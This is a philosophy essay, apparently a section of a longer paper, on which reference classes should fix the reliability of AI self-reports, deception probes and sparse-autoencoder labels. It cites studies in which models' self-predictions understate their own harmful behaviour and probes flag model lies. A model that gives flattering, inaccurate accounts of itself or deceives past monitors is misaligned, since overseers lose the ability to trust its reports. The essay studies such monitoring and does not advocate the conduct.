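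Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which researchers sort texts into groups by a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new texts. Earlier papers treated success as a sign that the model can read its own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the model's initial representations of the input words, before any layer had processed them. In a version about conflicts between what a model has learned and what the prompt states, the classifiers reached 48% to 57% accuracy over three groups, compared with 42% to 54% for the models.

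A reliabilist has no immediate reason to object if a model labels texts correctly by reading them rather than by inspecting itself, since the labels are just as true. But how the model gets its answers affects which new cases it will get right. Researchers trained the classifier that defined the groups on randomly shuffled labels, so that the groups no longer matched the meaning of the texts. The models then did little better than always choosing the more common label, although a model that read its activations could still have succeeded.

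Singh and colleagues set a stricter condition for introspection in the strong sense. The model must represent something *about* its own internal states. They admit that accuracy alone can't show this. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became too large could detect injections reliably without any such representation. Most reliabilists would believe that rule's output, so this condition seems to matter more for whether models introspect than for whether we should believe them.

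### Consistent answers that fit other models

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They used nine evaluations and twelve model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each academic subject. The researchers asked the model to predict these rates and calculated how well its predictions correlated with what it did. They then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". Averaged over models and evaluations, the correlations with the model's actual behaviour were:

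| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each on itself, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

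The models' predictions were consistent, so erratic answers do not explain the low figures. When the researchers split repeated predictions into halves, the two halves correlated at 0.8 to 0.95. But the predictions were barely specific to the model making them. After seeing the test questions, a model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. An extreme case of consistency without self-knowledge is Llama 3.3 70B, which predicted for every subject that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time.

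Models may predict their own behaviour poorly on some tests because little of that behaviour is specific to them. On a test of general knowledge, for example, models tend to find the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to one model. But the share was about 97% on one evaluation of whether agents follow company policies, and models predicted their own behaviour poorly there too. That share is an upper limit on what a model could report, because some stable quirks may leave no trace that it could use.

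On evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, predictions from a description were clearly lower, by 15 percentage points, when the question was about the model itself rather than AI agents in general. Asking about AI agents in general is therefore at least as good a way to find out how a model will behave, and it gets a less flattering answer. Although a narrower type usually gave a better idea of what to believe with probes, here "a model's account of AI agents" is at least as good a basis as the narrower "this model's account of itself".

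When models had seen the questions, their predictions about themselves added a little to what could be predicted from other models' behaviour, mainly on evaluations of demographic bias and of giving in to pushback. Blandfort and Pawar caution that this need not be self-knowledge, because a model could also improve on those predictions by reading the questions well.

### When the question changes the state

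Reports about the present have a different problem, because asking about a state can disturb it. *Don't Ask* tracked wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers trained a probe for each state and generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each model. At every turn they asked the model for ratings from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was "right now", and then left the question and answer out of the rest of the conversation. They read the probes during the model's response before the question and again just before it gave its rating.

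The question asking for a rating moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same position in the conversation without the question. A question about the length of the last response moved them just as far. Where ratings and probe scores were positively and significantly related, the scores explained on average 2.0% of the variation in ratings when read before the question, and 13.6% when read after it. A rating is therefore weak evidence of the state during the answer, and much weaker evidence of the earlier state that the questioner wanted to know about. People have the same difficulty when they judge the clarity of their peripheral vision by looking straight at an object, because they are then no longer seeing it peripherally.

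The ratings depended on the activations. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to any of the other three probes in only 9 of the 32. The model's ratings of its own state were also related almost as closely to its ratings of the *user's* state as to its ratings of "the assistant". So a self-report can be partly caused by internal states and still be a poor guide to the particular state it names.

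These results rely on probes, which have a generality problem of their own. The researchers checked that pushing a model along each probe's direction changed how it wrote, and that probe scores usually rose when, for example, they told a model to act happy. Still, the probe reading taken just before the answer might partly reflect the rating the model is about to give, in which case the 13.6% figure would overstate how informative the ratings are.

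### Reports that share a cause with behaviour

If grounding matters, it would help to detect it without already knowing whether a report is true. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, attempted this with models that choose on behalf of fictional characters. Each character has hidden weights for five attributes of some product. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The value of an option *x* is

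*U*(*x*) = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*₅*x*₅,

where each *p* is a weight and each *x* is an attribute, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers trained the open model Qwen3-32B to choose the better option for 100 characters, but never trained it to report the weights. Because they drew the weights at random, common sense could not supply the answers. They then inferred the weights from the model's choices, asked it in a separate conversation how heavily it had weighted each attribute, and correlated the two sets. They call this correlation faithfulness.

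After 1,000 training steps, the model chose well, but its reports were poor, with a faithfulness of 0.25. After 3,000 steps, its choices were only somewhat better, but faithfulness had risen to 0.83. The base model, task and question were the same, so a description of the process that omits the training stage would group together reports that differ greatly in faithfulness.

To look for a cause, the researchers trained small sets of extra weights, called adapters, on top of the early and late versions, one character at a time. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and how much to the reports. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 for the 32 adapters that reported faithfully and 0.08 for the 32 that did not. The researchers then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how well they worked for the other.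 The faithful adapters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of the full adapter's effect.

Atkinson and colleagues say their method separates groups, not individuals. The two groups' similarity scores overlap, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.10. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a random faithful adapter would score higher than a random unfaithful one about 82% of the time. That is useful but well short of settling whether to believe a given model. The setting is also narrow, with five known weights and a model speaking for a character rather than for itself.

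Some of the overlap may come from what the paper calls a correct confabulator, a model that reports its weights accurately through a process unconnected to its choices. If a researcher believes such a model and the relevant type is "this version's reports about these preferences", her belief is justified, because those reports are nearly always accurate. If the type is "reports unconnected to the behaviour they describe", her belief probably isn't justified, because most such reports would be wrong. Discovering what causes the reports gives her another type to consider, but reliabilists still have to specify which type determines whether her belief is justified.

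### Which divisions the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for dividing self-reports by question. A model can be reliable about its architecture, sometimes right about a planted concept, and nearly useless about how it would behave. The form of the question also matters. When Blandfort and Pawar asked which of two situations would produce more of some behaviour, rather than asking for a rate, the correlation between the answers and actual behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.22.

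The description of the process should also include how the model was trained. In the injection experiments, models trained only to predict text raised so many false alarms that none did better than chance overall, and some versions trained to avoid refusals also raised many. Training a model to describe itself may not fix this. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, which improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour. As a result, the models' self-descriptions partly reflected their behaviour before the training. Similarly, an old probe may no longer fit a model that has been updated.

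The case for treating introspection as a different process in each model depends on the task. Opus 4 and 4.1 were clearly the best of the Claude models at detecting injected concepts. But at predicting their own behaviour, frontier models beat smaller ones by a correlation of only 0.02 (margin of error −0.12 to 0.17), so they may have a modest advantage, but nobody has shown one.

The causal route is harder to use, because nobody can yet identify it from a single report, and because whether a report is grounded does not settle whether it is true. It is mainly useful for predicting whether reports that have been accurate so far will be accurate on new questions. If a model's reports about its preferences share a cause with its choices, there is some reason to expect them to stay accurate when training changes those preferences. Reports that merely repeat what is true of most AI assistants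 would probably be wrong about an unusual model, which is where a developer would most want them to be accurate.

"Self-report" is too broad a category to have a useful reliability. Suppose a model correctly answers every question about its architecture and half the questions about its motives. Its self-reports are 95% reliable if 90 of 100 questions concern architecture, but 55% reliable if 90 concern motives. The 50% rate for motives is a better guide than either figure to whether its next statement about its motives is true, unless questions about motives turn out to need dividing too.

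## Typing by mechanism, and measuring reliability over similar cases

Questions about a model's motives might need dividing further if the model uses more than one mechanism to answer them, because each mechanism arguably counts as a separate process type. Several reliabilists have tried to solve the generality problem for human beliefs in roughly this way, hoping that the facts about how a mind works will determine the relevant type so that nobody has to choose it.

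### One function or many

Alston starts from Goldman's idea that a process is an operation that turns inputs into outputs. When Smith looks at the maple, her visual experience is the input and her belief is the output. Her mind responds to some features of the experience, perhaps the shape of the leaves, and ignores others, such as the texture of the bark. Alston thinks that in doing so it carries out a function from certain features of an experience to a belief with a certain content. Because the function applies to many possible inputs, it determines how general the process type is. For Alston, the relevant type consists of all the episodes in which this function operates. The day of the week on which Smith saw the maple is irrelevant to the type, because it played no part in producing her belief.

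This solution requires what Alston calls psychological realism, the assumption that there is a fact about which function was operating. Suppose Sam believes that John will come to the party if he is well, and that John is well, and concludes that John will come. Sam may have followed the valid rule of inferring B from "if A then B" and "A", or he may draw this conclusion from any beliefs about John. The inference looks the same either way, so Alston suggests testing Sam on other inferences, some that fit the rule and some that don't. He admits that such tests never exclude every alternative, but he thinks there can be a fact about Sam's mind even if nobody can discover it. Alston believes reliabilists should give up if there is no such fact.

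Conee and Feldman reply that too many functions operate at once. One function maps the exact leaf shape Smith saw to the belief that a maple is nearby. A broader one maps a range of similar shapes to the same belief, and a still broader one maps various leaf shapes to beliefs about maples, oaks and elms. Smith's episode is an instance of all of them. Conee and Feldman compare it to a pot of water boiling at sea level, which is a case of water boiling at sea-level pressure, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling. Each description matches a real physical regularity, and nothing about the pot makes only one of those regularities real.

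Alston also suggests that the functions are maximally specific, so any difference in what the mind registers means a different function. This yields a single type, but Conee and Feldman argue that it is far too narrow. All the episodes in such a type normally end in the same belief, so if that belief is a mathematical truth, the type is perfectly reliable however foolishly the person arrived at it. In their other example, Smith and Jones each identify an elm leaf. Smith knows what elm leaves look like. Jones has made up the idea that the magic number for elms is nine, and he gets nine by counting the notches on the leaf and dividing by six. If only elm leaves have that number of notches, both of their maximally specific types are perfectly reliable, although Jones's numerology is the sort of process that reliabilists wanted to criticise.

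Probes are a good test of Alston's proposal because we know exactly which function they compute. The formula σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) applies to every list of activations *h*. But a probe that computes it for all transcripts also computes it for short exchanges, and we could also count the formula restricted to short exchanges as a function. So we can know the formula without knowing which of the two functions determines the relevant type.

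### Same algorithm, same parameters

Lyons tries to specify when to stop dividing processes into narrower types. In his theory, two process tokens belong to the same relevant type if and only if they have the same complete algorithm and the same parameter values.

An algorithm, in his sense, is a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. We can multiply two numbers by looking up the answer in a table, by adding one number to itself repeatedly, or by the digit-by-digit method taught in schools. These are three different algorithms because their steps differ, even though they give the same answers. Psychologists distinguish processes in this way. Many think, for instance, that people can read a word aloud either by finding the whole word in memory or by sounding out its letters.

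A parameter is a general psychological variable that systematically affects processing, such as mood, attention, or the contrast of the image on the retina. Lyons requires that psychological laws describe its effects. A belief's truth is not a parameter, because it doesn't affect how the mind produced the belief. The type for Smith's belief is then something like recognising natural objects by sight, with an image of a certain size and contrast and a certain amount of attention. The window pane is not part of the type unless the glass is tinted or frosted enough to change the image.

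Someone could still split an algorithm into one for recognising dogs and another for recognising cats. Lyons blocks this with, in effect, a lesion test. If any damage that destroyed a person's ability to recognise dogs would also destroy their ability to recognise cats, there is only one algorithm. This is a decent answer to the boiling-water objection, since it excludes narrow functions that no separate part of the mind carries out. It also excludes the probe's function restricted to short exchanges, because no part of a linear probe works only on those.

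Lyons accepts that the rule has a drawback. A birdwatcher might use one algorithm for all birds but, without knowing it, identify some species much better than others. If no parameter differs, the rule implies that all her beliefs about species are equally justified, including those about a species she always gets wrong. Lyons thinks we should not give a bad method credit where it happens to work, as when someone who "multiplies" by adding gets 2 × 2 right. He adds that differences in accuracy often come with differences in parameters. For example, the birdwatcher might check seven features before calling something a blue jay and only two before calling it a crow.

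### Pairing a belief with its evidence

A different approach is to leave the mechanism out of the description altogether. Comesaña, in *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?*, restates a proposal he first made in 2006, on which the relevant type is always "believing *p* on the basis of evidence *e*". Philosophers who explain justification by evidence also have to say which evidence a belief rests on, so he thinks reliabilists may help themselves to the same notion. On one version, the type is reliable if

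Pr(*p* | *e*) ≥ *r*,

which means that *p* is at least as probable, given *e*, as some threshold *r*. Comesaña adds that the person must not have a larger body of evidence that would make the type unreliable. Someone may believe that Fred is over nine years old because Fred has grey hair, but not if she also knows that Fred has a condition that turns hair grey early and has nothing else to go on.

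The added clause works well for a flag from a probe. In the invented example with 200 flags, the figure is 60% for a reader who has seen only the flag. If she also knows that the flag came from a coding session, the figure is 30%, and ignoring what she knows doesn't help her. So the type depends on what the reader knows, which seems fair to her. But the 60% depends on how many of the flags come from each kind of transcript, and her evidence doesn't settle which mixture to use.

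Comesaña grants that choosing which possible cases to count resembles the generality problem. He argues that the probability must be evidential, roughly how confident it would be rational to be in *p* given *e*. Since that already involves rational belief, he concludes that the resulting theory can't fulfill reliabilism's promise to explain justification in other terms.

Critics have also objected that pairs of belief and evidence are too narrow. The law that gravity weakens with the square of distance, for example, is always true, so anyone who believes it on the basis of *e* has used a perfectly reliable type of process, even if *e* is a horoscope. Counting possible worlds with different laws would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the worlds. The objection also applies to research on a saved checkpoint. Because the checkpoint's weights never change, the claim "Layer 20 of this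 checkpoint carries information about deception" is either always true or always false. If we count only actual cases, believing it on any evidence is therefore a process with a reliability of 100% or 0%, much as in the single-case problem.

*Solving the Current Generality Problem* (Wallbridge 2016) describes a driver, Henry, who knows that the area is full of fake barns but doesn't know that all the fakes are green and all the real barns are red. He sees a red barn and believes that there is a red barn in the field. On Comesaña's rule the type is reliable, because everything in that area that looks like a red barn is one. Wallbridge thinks that Henry is clearly not justified, because he would have taken a green fake for a real barn just as readily. Comesaña could broaden the evidence from "looks like a red barn" to "looks like a barn", but Wallbridge points out that we would then need a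 rule for how far to broaden it, which is the generality problem again.

### Where the process begins and ends

Lyons wrote about minds, although he mentions the idea that a psychological process might span several people. Applying his rule to interpretability tools goes beyond his paper. Before applying it, we have to decide how much of what happens between the transcript and the belief belongs to the process. The process could include only the reader, the reader and the tool, or the reader, the tool and the target model.

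Alston includes only what happens inside the person in the belief-forming process. He argues that a belief about a tree is not justified if the mind makes bad use of the visual experience, however well the light travels from the tree to the eye. On this view, the process starts when the flag appears on the screen, and it consists of recognising, understanding and accepting the flag. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, points out that users rarely see the factors that affect an AI system's accuracy. These factors therefore don't change how users process the output, and for Lyons they are not parameters. So if the reader accepts everything in the same way, one type covers flags from a good probe, flags from a probe that a model update has ruined, SAE labels and self-reports. This is a severe form of the no-distinction problem. A reader who trusts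 some tools more than others may have a different type for each level of trust, but her trust may not match the tools' accuracy.

One could defend this boundary by treating the reader's belief as an inference, but this moves the problem into one of her premises. She believes that the probe flagged the transcript and that its flags are usually correct, and she concludes that the model lied. By Goldman's clause about inference, her conclusion is justified if both beliefs are justified. But the second belief is true of short exchanges and false of coding sessions.

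If the process includes the tool, Lyons's rule gives a linear probe one algorithm for all inputs, because the probe goes through the same steps for every transcript. The probe's weights are probably best seen as parameters, since Lyons counts the weight that the visual system gives to each depth cue as a parameter. Two probes with the same design but different training then belong to different types. This is a welcome result, given how much better Kumar's probe did at layer 34 than at layer 27. But short exchanges and coding sessions still belong to the same type, as the birdwatcher's species do.

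Text length may be an exception for some probes. Kramár and colleagues' first probe for cyberattacks averaged over every token in a prompt, so the number of tokens changed how much each one counted, which makes length look like a parameter. In Lyons's example, the size of the numbers is a parameter for someone who multiplies by repeated addition because it affects how long the calculation takes. Length isn't a parameter for a probe that uses only the last token's activations, even if long texts change those activations and make the probe just as inaccurate. The rule would therefore separate long prompts from short ones for the first probe but not for the second.

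For SAEs, the result of the lesion test depends on the design. In the standard design, each feature has its own encoder weights, and we could delete all the other features without changing when this one is active. By the lesion test, each feature is then a separate mechanism, and the type is "believing this feature's label". In a TopK design, whether a feature is active depends on the others, so the whole dictionary seems to be one mechanism. It would be odd if this difference in design settled whether to judge a label by its own feature's record or by the whole dictionary's.

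If the process also includes the target model, the rule can divide the inputs. (For self-reports it always does, because the tool is the target model.) A model may handle short factual questions and long coding sessions with different circuits, which are groups of connected components that perform a task together. The rule would then separate the flags by circuit, as it separates the two ways of reading a word aloud. We could check this by disabling one circuit and seeing whether the model can still do the other task. Atkinson and colleagues ran roughly this kind of test on choices and self-reports in their experiment with adapters.

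This boundary seems the most promising, because circuits might divide inputs where a probe's reliability changes, and we could find the divisions without looking at the probe's scores. But it could divide inputs too finely. If a model is a large collection of rough rules for particular situations, nearly every transcript may use its own combination of rules. Lyons faces a similar worry about parameters that vary continuously, such as image contrast. Like Alston, he replies that reliability doesn't depend on the actual track record alone, and he adds that we could group nearby values into ranges, as long as we fix the grouping method in advance.

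Typing by circuit is also circular. To sort flags this way, we have to know which circuit handled each transcript, and we learn that through interpretability research. Suppose a researcher uses SAE features to conclude that one circuit produces lies in short exchanges and another produces lies in coding sessions. Her belief about the circuits is only as well justified as her reading of the features, and to assess that reading we need a process type for it. We would therefore have to trust some interpretability results before we could use this typing to decide which ones to trust.

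A reliabilist can reply that beliefs may be justified even if nobody knows their process type. Alston's realism allows for this, so what makes the researcher's belief justified need not involve a circle. The circle affects people who want to find out whether the belief is justified, including anyone who validates a probe. Some evidence about circuits avoids this circle. If we disable a component and the model stops answering factual questions correctly, we only need to trust our marking of its answers. But somebody still has to decide which components to group into one circuit, and such experiments won't always settle that.

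### Counting fewer cases

Buijsman leaves the process type broad and narrows the range of evaluation. In his main example, a person who can't see an image believes an AI system that outputs "dog". She knows little about the system, except perhaps that it did well in tests. Buijsman treats this as a case of testimony. A good system gets more than 90% of its test images right, so her belief looks justified. But the test covers only a small part of what the system could receive, and Buijsman argues that almost any such system would be unreliable over all possible inputs.

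Most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless, and image classifiers usually have no way to label them as such. Tiny changes to an ordinary photograph can also make a system misclassify a yellow bus as an ostrich. Classifiers can fail on realistic images too. In an experiment by Alcorn and colleagues that Buijsman cites, a classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of all possible poses, and it labelled a scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute. Accurate systems can also fail when the world changes, as systems that predicted demand for products did when the Covid-19 pandemic began and people suddenly bought far more face masks and hand gel.

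Buijsman nevertheless thinks that people can get justified beliefs from AI systems, which are often very accurate on the inputs they actually receive. If the process type is simply believing the system's output, and that type is unreliable over all inputs, then a reliabilist who agrees with him has to measure reliability over only some of those inputs.

Buijsman argues that most of the main solutions to the generality problem don't support a narrower type, such as believing this system in these circumstances at this time. On Comesaña's rule, the user's evidence is the output "dog", whatever image produced it. On Lyons's rule, the user and the system both go through the same steps every time. Some philosophers let ordinary descriptions settle the type, and people tend to use broad ones such as "seeing" or "hearing", so they would probably say that the user believed the AI. Beebe's rule is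 the exception because it divides types by every factor that affects the chance of a true belief. Buijsman agrees with critics that this rule ends up separating true beliefs from false ones.

Buijsman's treatment of Lyons is open to question. A neural network carries out the same arithmetic on every input, but if its outputs depend mainly on different circuits for different inputs, it might count as running several algorithms under Lyons's lesion test. His argument is stronger for a linear probe, which has no circuits to separate, as long as the process does not include the target model.

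### Normal circumstances

To count fewer inputs, we need a rule for choosing them. Graham's *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012) suggests one candidate by tying justification to the normal functioning of a process whose function is to reliably produce true beliefs. A process has this function if it persists partly because it reliably produces true beliefs, as eyesight presumably does. Buijsman takes this view to imply that we should measure reliability in normal circumstances, meaning those in which the process acquired its function. He thinks the view covers AI systems, since developers train them to make few errors, but he finds no satisfactory account of which circumstances are normal for them.

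If normal circumstances are those that resemble the training data, they can exclude normal cases that developers left out. Image classifiers have misread stop signs with a few pieces of tape on them, and Buijsman thinks the fault lies with the data rather than with using the system on such signs. Defining normal circumstances by what the designers had in mind would let a designer make a system unreliable merely by intending it for more uses. It would also exclude uses the designers did not foresee. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 turned out to be good at tasks its makers had not expected, and Buijsman does not think that is a reason to distrust it on those tasks.

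Buijsman argues against relying on our everyday sense of what is normal, using the example of systems that classify faces by gender. In a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, accuracy was about 99% for white men and as low as 65.3% for other groups. Nearly all of these faces are normal, and people used the systems on the whole population, so counting all normal faces mixes the high accuracy for white men with the lower accuracy for other groups. Buijsman finds it plausible that a user is justified in believing the output for a white man's face, because the system's accuracy there is no accident but a result of training mostly on such faces.

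An engineer who validates a probe faces the same choice. She could measure its reliability over transcripts like those in the training set, transcripts of the kind the probe's designers had in mind, or transcripts the model ordinarily produces. Many deception probes would look excellent on the first group and poor on the last.

### Similar contents and similar inputs

Buijsman proposes two restrictions. The first is to count only cases with similar *contents*. If the system's output is "hammer", we should look at the images it classifies as hammers and the images that really show hammers, including those it missed. This matters because image classifiers are good at recognising teapots, cats and hammers, for example, but bad at screens and printers.

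The second restriction is to count only cases with similar *inputs*. As an example of how to measure similarity, Buijsman gives a formula that Wachter and colleagues used in 2017. The distance between two inputs *x* and *x*′ is

dist(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ.

Here *k* runs over the input variables, such as the pixels of an image or the entries on a loan application. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical member of the population is from the median on variable *k*. Suppose MADₖ is £10,000 for income and 8 years for age. Two applicants whose incomes differ by £5,000 and whose ages differ by 16 years are then 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 apart. Without the division, differences in income would count for far more than differences in age.

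The process is reliable for a white man's face, where the similar inputs are mostly faces of other white men, but unreliable for a Black woman's face, where the system does badly on the similar inputs. The system and the user's way of believing it are the same in both cases. Buijsman wants to include only plausible changes to the input, which excludes giving the face a third eye. The range of inputs also has to be fairly large and chosen without looking at where the process succeeds.

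Finally, Buijsman requires that the reliability not be accidental. In an example he takes from Henderson and Horgan, Fortuna has seen only one barn in her life, a yellow one, and now takes every yellow building for a barn. She happens to be in an area where all the yellow buildings are barns, so she is right every time, but by luck. Buijsman leaves a full account of such luck to future work, so his proposal does not yet fully explain how to distinguish a well-trained system from a lucky one.

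Buijsman does not discuss probes, but his first restriction gives an awkward result for them. It requires us to count the lies that the probe missed as well as the transcripts that it flagged. In everyday use (setting B in the earlier example), the probe raised 60 correct flags and 297 false ones and missed 40 lies, so the ratio is 60/397, or 15.1%, close to the precision of 16.8%. But a very cautious probe might catch only 20 lies in 100 and never raise a false flag. Anyone who believes its flags is always right. Yet if readers take unflagged transcripts to be honest, the process produces only 20 true beliefs in the 100 cases that count, and so is classed as unreliable. Buijsman sets aside how to calculate reliability, so he could give missed lies less weight. For someone deciding whether to believe a flag, it would be simpler to leave the missed lies out.

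### Which transcripts are similar?

The second restriction has a more serious difficulty, because a transcript can resemble others in its text or in the activations that it produces. Suppose a probe flags an answer about the capital of Australia that the model gave in the style of a pirate. We have three groups of other flagged transcripts, with 100 in each, and we scale both distances so that two random transcripts are typically about 1 apart. The figures are invented:

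| Other flagged transcripts | Distance in text | Distance in activations | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers to the same question | 0.3 | 1.4 | 92 |
| Pirate-style answers to other questions | 0.9 | 0.4 | 55 |
| Long coding sessions | 2.0 | 2.1 | 30 |

If we count transcripts within a distance of 0.5, reliability is 92% when we measure similarity by text and 55% when we measure it by activations. On the text measure, the flag therefore strongly supports the belief that the model lied, but on the activation measure it barely does. Extending the cut-off to 1.0 for text or 1.5 for activations changes both figures to 73.5%, because both measures then include the first two groups. If we include every transcript, the figure is 59%. Choosing a distance is therefore another form of our original choice between "this probe", "this probe on questions like this one" and "this probe on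 answers in this style".

Buijsman speaks of similarity in the input to the process, but what the input is depends on where we draw the boundary of the process. The input is a list of activations if the process consists of the reader and the probe, and it is the text if the process also includes the target model.

There is a good argument for using activations, since the probe has nothing else to work with. But whether the reader's belief is true can depend on things the activations hardly reflect. For example, Kumar's probe couldn't distinguish successful lies from failed ones, in which the answer was right. A reader who concludes from a flag that the answer is false would want to separate these cases, and the words of the answer might do that better than the activations.

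Even if we settle on activations, there are many ways to measure distance between them. We could use only the direction the probe reads and call two transcripts close when *w*·*h* is nearly the same for both. The similar cases are then those with similar scores, whether they come from short exchanges or coding sessions, so the class is broad again. Or we could give every direction equal weight, but then thousands of differences that the probe ignores would affect which transcripts are close. Wachter and colleagues' formula adds up differences variable by variable, so its result depends on which variables we use to describe the activations. We could use SAE features, but given Paulo and Belrose's results, dictionaries trained with different random seeds might well give different neighbours for the same transcript.

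Buijsman requires us to fix the range without looking at where the process succeeds. This prevents an engineer from choosing the text measure for its 92% result, but it gives her no basis for choosing a measure beforehand. People can roughly agree on which faces look alike, but nobody has comparable intuitions about lists of several thousand numbers.

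## Typing by statistical relevance, and using many reference classes at once

An engineer who lacks a good measure of similarity could use the probe's results to decide which differences matter. She can count Mondays and Tuesdays together if the probe's flags are correct equally often on both days, but she should count short and long transcripts separately if the flags are correct more often on short ones. In 2004 the philosopher James Beebe proposed a solution to the generality problem based on this idea. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, credit him with an exact rule that addresses the problem directly and stays within reliabilism, but they prove that the rule doesn't work.

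### Beebe's rule

Beebe first limits the candidates to types in which every episode solves the same information-processing problem, by the same algorithm, in a mind with the same basic capacities. Many types still qualify, because adding an irrelevant detail to a qualifying type produces another one. For example, if recognising trees by a certain algorithm qualifies, so does recognising trees by that algorithm on Wednesdays.

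To get rid of such details, Beebe looks at how often each type leads to true beliefs. Suppose *T* is a type and *F* is a factor that is present in some of its episodes. Then *F* splits *T* if

P(true | *T* and *F*) ≠ P(true | *T*).

A type is homogeneous if no factor splits it. For Beebe, the relevant type is the broadest homogeneous type that contains the episode and shares its problem, algorithm and basic capacities.

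When Smith recognises a maple from nearby in bright light, Beebe's rule first divides the type "recognising trees by this algorithm" by distance, because people are right more often about near trees. It then divides the type for near trees by light. The day of the week presumably makes no difference to reliability, so the division stops at recognising near trees in bright light. Beebe means to avoid both of Feldman's problems this way. The rule keeps dividing a type while its parts differ in reliability, so it shouldn't group careful beliefs with careless ones. It then takes the broadest type that is left, so it shouldn't end up with a single case.

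In an invented example, a probe's flags are correct less often on long transcripts than on short ones, so length splits the type. On short transcripts, the probe has raised 400 flags, half on geography answers and half on medicine answers. It was right 80% of the time on geography and 40% on medicine. Half of the flagged answers on each topic were plain and half were stylised, and the probe was right 80% of the time on plain answers and 40% on stylised ones. Topic and style therefore also split the type. Dividing by both gives four classes of 100 flags, and 70 of the flags on stylised geography answers were correct. If nothing else affects accuracy, then under Beebe's rule the reliability of such a flag is 70%, which seems sensible.

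### How reliability collapses into truth

Something else always does make a difference, however, namely whether the belief is true. Dutant and Olsson's proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the rule selects the type *T* for a flag, and the belief that the flag led to is true.
2. Let *F* be the factor "led to a true belief". Every episode in *T* that has this factor led to a true belief, so P(true | *T* and *F*) = 1.
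3. *T* is homogeneous, so *F* does not split it. P(true | *T*) must therefore be 1 as well.
4. If the belief is false, the factor "led to a false belief" shows in the same way that P(true | *T*) = 0.

So the rule either selects no type, as Goldman feared, or selects a perfectly reliable type for every true belief and a perfectly unreliable type for every false one. A true belief that came from wishful thinking would then be perfectly justified. Beebe's conditions on the problem, algorithm and capacities don't prevent this, because if a type meets them, so does every part of it. In the probe example, the rule divides the 100 flags on stylised geography into the 70 correct ones and the 30 incorrect ones. This is as bad as the single-case problem, even though neither class is small.

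If we count only flags that the probe has actually raised, ordinary features of the text can separate the correct flags from the incorrect ones just as well as "led to a true belief," a factor that may look like a trick. As long as no two of the 100 transcripts are identical, some list of words and phrases will pick out exactly the 70 correct flags.

Dutant and Olsson consider two ways of ignoring small differences. The first is to let a factor split a type only if it moves the reliability across the threshold for justification, say 80%. This fails because a type with a reliability of 60% still splits, since its true beliefs alone have a reliability of 100%. True beliefs therefore always end up in reliable types, and for a similar reason false beliefs always end up in unreliable ones. The second is to ignore any factor that changes the reliability by less than a fixed amount. This also fails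 if the amount is under 50 percentage points, because separating a type's true beliefs from its false ones always changes the reliability by at least 50 points for one of the two groups.

### Factors that do not mention truth

Beebe took the idea of homogeneity from the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, who had used it for probabilities but restricted which factors could divide a class. When we want the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn, Salmon lets us consider draws made with the left hand separately, but not draws of a red ball, because we can't pick those out without knowing the outcome. Beebe left this restriction out. If it is restored, the proof no longer works, and types can have a reliability between 0% and 100%.

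The restriction excludes too little, though. Dutant and Olsson imagine that Smith takes any tree with biggish leaves for a maple. His method is bad, and his belief that he sees a maple is unjustified. But he is right much more often if he is near maples, so "near maples" divides the type into narrower ones, and his may be reliable. That factor does not obviously refer to the truth of his belief. Even if we exclude it, we would also have to exclude "where there were maples a few seconds ago" and "near DNA that only maples have". Dutant and Olsson trace the trouble to Salmon's aim of finding the chance of a single event in its actual circumstances, which can be high through luck alone.

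A bad probe can be right by luck in the same way. Suppose it flags every answer that contains an exclamation mark. On transcripts where hidden instructions tell the model to deceive, nearly all its flags are correct because nearly all the answers are deceptive. The instructions are there before the probe runs, so Salmon's restriction allows them as a factor. A reader who knows nothing about them would then be justified in believing the flag.

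Arithmetic gives an even simpler case. The person in Lyons's example who "multiplies" by adding will say that 3 × 5 is 8, but also that 2 × 2 is 4. Her answer is right when *mn* = *m* + *n*, which is the same as

(*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) = 1.

Among the 81 problems with numbers from 1 to 9, only 2 × 2 satisfies this, so her method is right 1.2% of the time. "Both numbers are 2" is an ordinary factor, and we can tell whether it is present without checking her answer. It raises the reliability from 1.2% to 100%, so under Beebe's rule her belief about 2 × 2 is perfectly justified, even with Salmon's restriction.

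Lyons avoids this result because he treats the difference between 2 × 2 and 3 × 5 as "mere content", which does not make the process different. Even if the size of the second number counts as a parameter for her, she is right about only one of the nine problems that end in "× 2". Lyons also stresses that his parameters differ from Beebe's factors, since a parameter need not affect reliability and a factor need not affect processing.

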